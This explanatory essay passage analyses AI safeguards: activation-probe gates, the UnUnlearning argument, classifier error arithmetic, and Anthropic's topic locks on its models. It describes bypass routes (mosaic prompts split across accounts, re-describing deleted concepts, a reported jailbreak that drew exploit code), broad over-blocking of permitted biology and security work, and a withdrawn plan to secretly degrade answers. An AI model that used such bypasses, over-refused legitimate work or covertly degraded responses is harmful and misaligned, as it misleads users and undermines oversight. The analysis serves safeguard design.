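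Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, developed a gate partly in response to mosaic prompts. It is meant to stop an assistant with access to private records from disclosing them to the wrong person. A linear probe computes the score

s = a · w

where a is the activation at the end of the user's message and w is a direction learned from harmful and harmless examples. The gate stops the message if s reaches a threshold. A further measure, which they call activation velocity, tracks how far the activations drift towards a violation over the conversation, so it can catch a series of messages that each look innocent.

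By default, the gate reads the activation before the answer begins, so it may miss a request that the model works out only while writing, whereas ST2U checks every token. NeuroFilter also follows a single conversation, so it wouldn't connect information that a user collected in parts through separate accounts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that activation monitors are harder to bypass than text filters in many cases but need calibration, and that text filters should be one layer among several.

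Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the work began with the question of whether anyone can align models "externally without understanding how they work inside", and that the answer is no. That is fair as a claim about what external filters with less computing power than the model can guarantee. The magazine goes further and suggests that any defence a provider builds can be bypassed, but the theorem doesn't establish that for filters that match the model's computing power or read its activations.

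### Describing what a model has forgotten

Deletion avoids all of these problems if the model has nothing to reveal. Shumailov and Papernot, who co-wrote *Position*, also worked on the best-known argument against relying on deletion. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) accept that unlearning may work perfectly and consider what the user could still do.

Their example is a model that knows about animals from six basic features:

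cat = ears + eyes + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose a developer forbids all discussion of tigers and removes the concept completely from a model. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped" because it needs them to describe zebras. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat and ask questions about it. The model can reason about the animal much as it could before, even without a name for it.

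This works because of in-context learning, the ability of language models to use information from the prompt without any change to their weights. If M is the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, x a question about tigers and c the user's description, the claim is that

M(x) ≈ M′(c + x)

Exact unlearning doesn't help, because a model trained without any text about tigers can still use a description of them. Removing the text about stripes as well would make the model worse at zebras. Removable modules have the same weakness, since switching one off at best leaves a model equivalent to one that never saw the material.

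The paper reports no experiments, and its argument matters less the more the user has to explain to the model. For the tiger, a few words are enough. For a whole field such as virology, the user would need a very long description that only an expert could write. Some facts don't follow from any description. For example, even a long account of what the World Health Organization does won't let a model work out that it was founded in 1948. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to forbidden abilities and exclude privacy. That makes sense, because a user who tells the model what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living has learned nothing from the model.

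Filtering and deletion are difficult when a topic can be pieced together mostly from ordinary knowledge. School chemistry, for example, is useful to many people, and developers can't easily predict what a model could derive from it with a little help. Predicting this will likely get harder as models become better at reasoning.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning is an incomplete solution and that providers also need filters to stop users from reintroducing the removed knowledge. They add that these filters are probably limited too, citing the earlier work on mosaic prompts. They also consider explicitly teaching a model that certain knowledge is off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses, and users might learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

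Deletion can still help, because a user has to explain the missing concept to the model, whereas an intact model can respond to a brief or indirect question. This excludes people who can't explain the concept, and the explanation gives a filter more text to recognise.

### From worst cases to ordinary attackers

A proof that some disguise must succeed doesn't establish how often disguises succeed, which has to be measured. It also doesn't show whether anyone could find a working disguise in a minute or an expert would need months. That difference may determine whether an intercept is worth having for a provider.

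The number of attempts also matters. Suppose an intercept misses 5% of disguised requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 40 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one request through. If the provider closes an account after three stopped requests, the chance falls to 14% per account. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failures. A determined person can also open more accounts, but each one takes time and may leave evidence.

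Strict rules also affect honest users. If an intercept wrongly stops 0.05% of their questions, an honest user who asks 1,000 questions has about a 1.4% chance of being stopped at least three times, so a provider would probably want a person to review accounts before closing them.

The results on mosaic prompts and computing power matter most when a provider relies on intercepts alone to keep knowledge of a dangerous field from skilled and patient people, and much less when it wants to keep a private detail from casual users. Locks that open for authorised users are also vulnerable to mosaic prompts. In SudoLM, the model itself recognises the topic, so there is no weak external filter to evade, but an unauthorised user can still collect public answers and combine them.

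UnUnlearning weakens the case for deletion and removable modules when the removed knowledge follows from what remains, but it has little effect on the case for deleting isolated facts. A provider that switches off a virology module would still have to check what users paste into the prompt.

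## What topic locks do in public use

Anthropic has relied on intercepts to guard several dangerous fields in a public model since 9 June 2026, when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the intercepts in place, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations with some of them lifted. Both have the same weights, so what Mythos can do and Fable can't is a fair measure of the lock's effect.

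Anthropic had offered the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. Shortly before the June launch, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a wide release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on the problem.

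### What Fable 5 passes to a weaker model

The intercepts are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists three areas they covered at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier detected one of these, the service told the user and switched to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

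A fallback model makes a false positive less harmful. A student whose question about cell division triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. A fallback also suits a lock meant to withhold unusual ability rather than a particular fact, since Opus 4.8 can discuss viruses but is less useful to someone trying to design one.

Fable 5's biology lock diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, whatever their purpose. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough. One reason was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into the body. Even without special training for the task, Mythos-class models were better than models built for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill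 could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic later published the four cybersecurity categories that its classifiers try to tell apart. "Dual use" means that an activity can serve both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
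| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, reading logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The third row reflects what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifier to also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many of the false positives therefore resulted from policy, and a more accurate classifier alone would not have removed them.

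Anthropic reported from its own early measurement that the safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so a biologist might see a fallback in every session while a programmer who never mentions biology might not see one in months. The figure is also not a false-positive rate, because a session can contain many requests.

### Tests before launch and a bypass soon after

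The external tests that Anthropic reported were mostly encouraging. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner asked for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of these single requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known disguises. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate how high a missed-match rate the test could have overlooked. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

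Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A lock that opens only for some users requires the provider to know who they are.

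In its defence, Anthropic said the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. It said that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the missed match gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic made this comparison itself, although it says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong.

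Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Every user had lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of one apparently harmless miss, which gives a provider a strong commercial reason to tolerate false positives.

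### Who ran into the lock

Complaints began at once. On 10 June, the day after the launch, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). The service actually diverted such questions to Opus 4.8, which answered them, but people who had chosen the newer model may not have cared about the difference between a diversion and a refusal. In *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the trade publication pharmaphorum reported a backlash from AI researchers over the diversions. Anthropic was promoting the model's value for drug discovery while sending questions about biological research to an older one.

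Security researchers had a different complaint, which was that Fable 5's classifiers blocked ordinary professional work. By design, the classifiers blocked both penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, and hunting for bugs in return for a reward. Anthropic accepts that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

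During the suspension, Anthropic cited users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as a sign that the safeguards were strong. Those complaints are weak evidence, much weaker than the red-team results, because a safeguard that blocked questions at random would draw the same complaints and still miss most harmful questions.

### A lock that users would not have seen

Anthropic had planned to treat questions about developing frontier AI models differently. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as giving degraded responses to these questions. Under the plan, users would not have known when this happened, but Anthropic withdrew the hidden version after protests.

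Hiding an intercept can keep an attacker from realising that anything intervened, because they still receive a plausible, if poor, answer. With a notice, they would know that the attempt had failed and that they should try another.

For honest users, a hidden intercept is worse than a refusal. A researcher whose permitted question set off the classifier would have received a bad answer that appeared to come from a good model, with no particular reason to check it. Users can't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would also have had a harder time correcting its mistakes. An outside group testing how well Fable 5 does AI research would have unknowingly measured the effect of the lock. ECO and GUARD-IT, whose altered answers can look like ordinary mistakes, would cause the same problems in a commercial service.

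By November Anthropic was restricting AI research in another way. While training its next version, Fable 5.2, it limited gains in some abilities that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says Fable 5.2 performs about as well in these areas as its Opus 5.5 model, and that related abilities such as coding did not suffer. This restriction has no classifier to evade and produces no false positives. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share their weights, so Anthropic can't restore the ability for a vetted user by switching off an intercept.

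### Why most stopped requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier stops mostly harmless requests when the locked topic is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 200 ask for something the provider really wants to withhold. The classifier has a missed-match rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. (All of these numbers are invented.) It then stops 190 of the 200 restricted requests and 9,998 of the 999,800 harmless ones. The share of stopped requests that were harmless is

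9,998 / (9,998 + 190) ≈ 98%

In general, if p is the share of requests that are restricted, f the false-positive rate and m the missed-match rate,

harmless share = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

Reducing m hardly changes the result. Even with no missed matches, 98% of stopped requests would still be harmless. Reducing f has more effect, but even an 85% cut, from 1% to 0.15%, leaves about 1,500 harmless requests among 1,690 stopped, or 89%. A user who gets a fallback notice can therefore be right nearly every time in thinking the question was harmless, even if the classifier works as well as anyone could expect.

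Suppose the provider gets that 85% cut by raising the threshold, and the missed-match rate rises from 5% to 20%. The classifier then lets through about 8,500 harmless requests that it used to stop, along with 30 more restricted ones. This is worthwhile only if letting one restricted request through does less harm than diverting about 280 harmless ones. Most people would easily accept that exchange for medical questions about a rash, but they might not for requests that could help someone build a weapon.

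### How Anthropic loosened the lock

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) acknowledged that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company had since rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork should have noticed the difference most. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

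In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and relaxed the cybersecurity lock. The model could now look for software vulnerabilities but still could not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing and for vulnerability scans of compiled programs also still fell back. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with further reductions. Anthropic made all the measurements in the table.

| Release | Reported change | Compared with |
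|---|---|---|
| August update | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Fable 5.1 |

These figures probably don't measure the same thing on the same traffic, since the September figure comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the November one also covers its chat service and Cowork. If they did, biology fallbacks would now be at 9% of their original level (0.15 × 0.60) and cybersecurity blocks at 16% of their level before Fable 5.1 (0.40 × 0.40).

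Anthropic's descriptions of these figures also vary. In August, the 85% referred to all biology fallbacks, but in *Made with Fable 5.1* it refers to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The same announcement describes the 60% for cybersecurity once as a reduction in false positives and once as a reduction in interventions, which isn't the same thing because an intervention may be correct. Part of that reduction came from permitting vulnerability searches. The classifier now correctly allows requests it had correctly stopped under the old rules, so this part of the reduction doesn't show that it got better at recognising anything.

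The August and September announcements give no missed-match rate before or after the changes. In November Anthropic told users only that the safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1. An 85% fall in fallbacks could mean that the classifier now separates harmless and dangerous biology better, or that Anthropic moved the threshold. The company's own account suggests some of both, since it describes a classifier that is better at subtle distinctions and illustrates the change with a boundary that has moved to let more requests through. Outsiders can't tell how much protection the company gave up, if any, without the missed-match rate on a fixed set of restricted requests, measured before and after the changes.

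The lock still lowers some benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The two are the same model, so most of the gap probably comes from tasks that set off the safeguards and went to a weaker model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task that set off the safeguards. For the newer pair, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on a set of scientific research tasks. These are different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the lock now reduces performance less.

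### OpenAI's monitor in two stages

OpenAI uses two models to check for biological threats, according to its system card for ChatGPT agent (2025). A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether the answer falls into one of the company's categories of biological threat.

The system stops a request only if both stages flag it, so the rates multiply:

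share of restricted requests caught = c₁ × c₂

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here c₁ and f₁ are the shares of restricted and harmless requests that the first stage flags, and c₂ and f₂ are the shares that the second stage flags among those it receives. If c₁ is 99%, f₁ is 5%, c₂ is 95% and f₂ is 4%, the reasoning model has to read only about 50,000 of the invented million requests. Together the stages stop 188 of the 200 restricted requests, two fewer than the single classifier did. They also stop about 2,000 harmless requests, compared with 10,000 for the single classifier.

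The first stage can be broad because its flags aren't final, but it must miss little because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ saves computation in a similar way, although its first stage screens for suspicious exchanges rather than a topic.

OpenAI has also published a missed-match figure, though for an earlier monitor. Its system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) reports testing a reasoning monitor on 309 unsafe conversations about biological risk, collected from about 1,000 hours of red-teaming. The monitor missed four, a recall (share caught) of 98.7%. OpenAI cautioned that the test replayed finished conversations and didn't cover people who try something new after a block. The figure also doesn't measure errors on harmless requests, so it has the opposite gap from Anthropic's. Users and regulators need both error rates from the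 same version at the same threshold to judge an intercept.

### Access for vetted users

Both companies open the lock for some professionals by checking the user's account, which avoids putting a key inside the model. Mythos 5 first went to the Glasswing partners, with only the cybersecurity intercepts lifted. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry intercepts for biologists and keep the cybersecurity ones.

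Two programmes now handle most applications. The Cyber Verification Program began by reducing safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Anthropic promised to add Mythos-class models and offered $35 million in credits to organisations that secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The Life Sciences Verification Program enrolled its first participants, in partnership with the US government, around the release of Mythos 5.1, which only a set of US organisations could use at the time. By November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had expanded both programmes, and organisations could apply to either for access to Mythos.

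OpenAI's counterpart for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu had already enrolled in it when he applied to Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, and he describes the two as similar in his blog post about applying, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic also allows some access by approving a task instead of vetting each user. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether the customer has fixed them. This may suit many defenders better than applying for access, but it doesn't help researchers whose work doesn't fit the product.

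Locks of this kind also reduce users' privacy somewhat. At the June launch, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers' traffic, be stored for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. After customers objected, the company developed a system that monitors data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In November the system was still in private testing, and eligible customers could keep their zero-retention terms in the meantime.

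### Whether to start broad

Anthropic launched with a broad lock mainly to avoid a delay. A precise classifier takes weeks or months to build, and the company says it would have had to hold back the whole model for that long without the broad lock. Restricting part of the model for biologists let programmers, lawyers and analysts use Fable 5 in June. The company could also correct an overly strict lock within weeks, but it could not undo dangerous help the model had already given.

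The second part of the case is that harmful and useful biology look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to study such a toxin could come from a pharmacologist or from someone posing as one. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, gives some independent support for caution, finding that successive models have become clearly better at tasks relevant to biological risk. Some newer models score lower than older ones, but only because providers have added safeguards that block the riskier tasks.

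Critics of the lock can point to two of Anthropic's own statements. The company says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its internal drug design work about tenfold, and it conceded in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If both are true, researchers outside the programme are losing a great deal. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* treats the August update as a bet on this tension between access and safety.

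Restoring users' trust is harder than correcting a threshold. The fallback notices helped maintain trust because users at least knew which model had answered. The plan to secretly degrade some answers damaged it, and withdrawing the plan doesn't let anyone verify that no similar intercept exists.

A private company, in consultation with one government, also decides which laboratories may use its strongest model for biology. That government had already shown in June that it could close the model to foreign nationals at short notice. A small laboratory outside the United States may have an excellent reason to study a virus and still be among the last to get access. Better classifiers would not change this, and removable modules such as GRAM would not either, because someone would still have to decide who gets the virology module.

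The case for starting broad is convincing for the first few weeks, when the provider knows least about its classifier's errors and can still correct them easily. It weakens the longer legitimate researchers wait, and the August update suggests that Anthropic could have permitted many elementary questions earlier. The balance is less clear for advanced virology. Most people who send such requests are presumably researchers, so the average missed match may do little harm, but the worst one could be catastrophic. Anthropic gives that worst case more weight than its critics do, and the fallback statistics it has published aren't enough to determine who is right.
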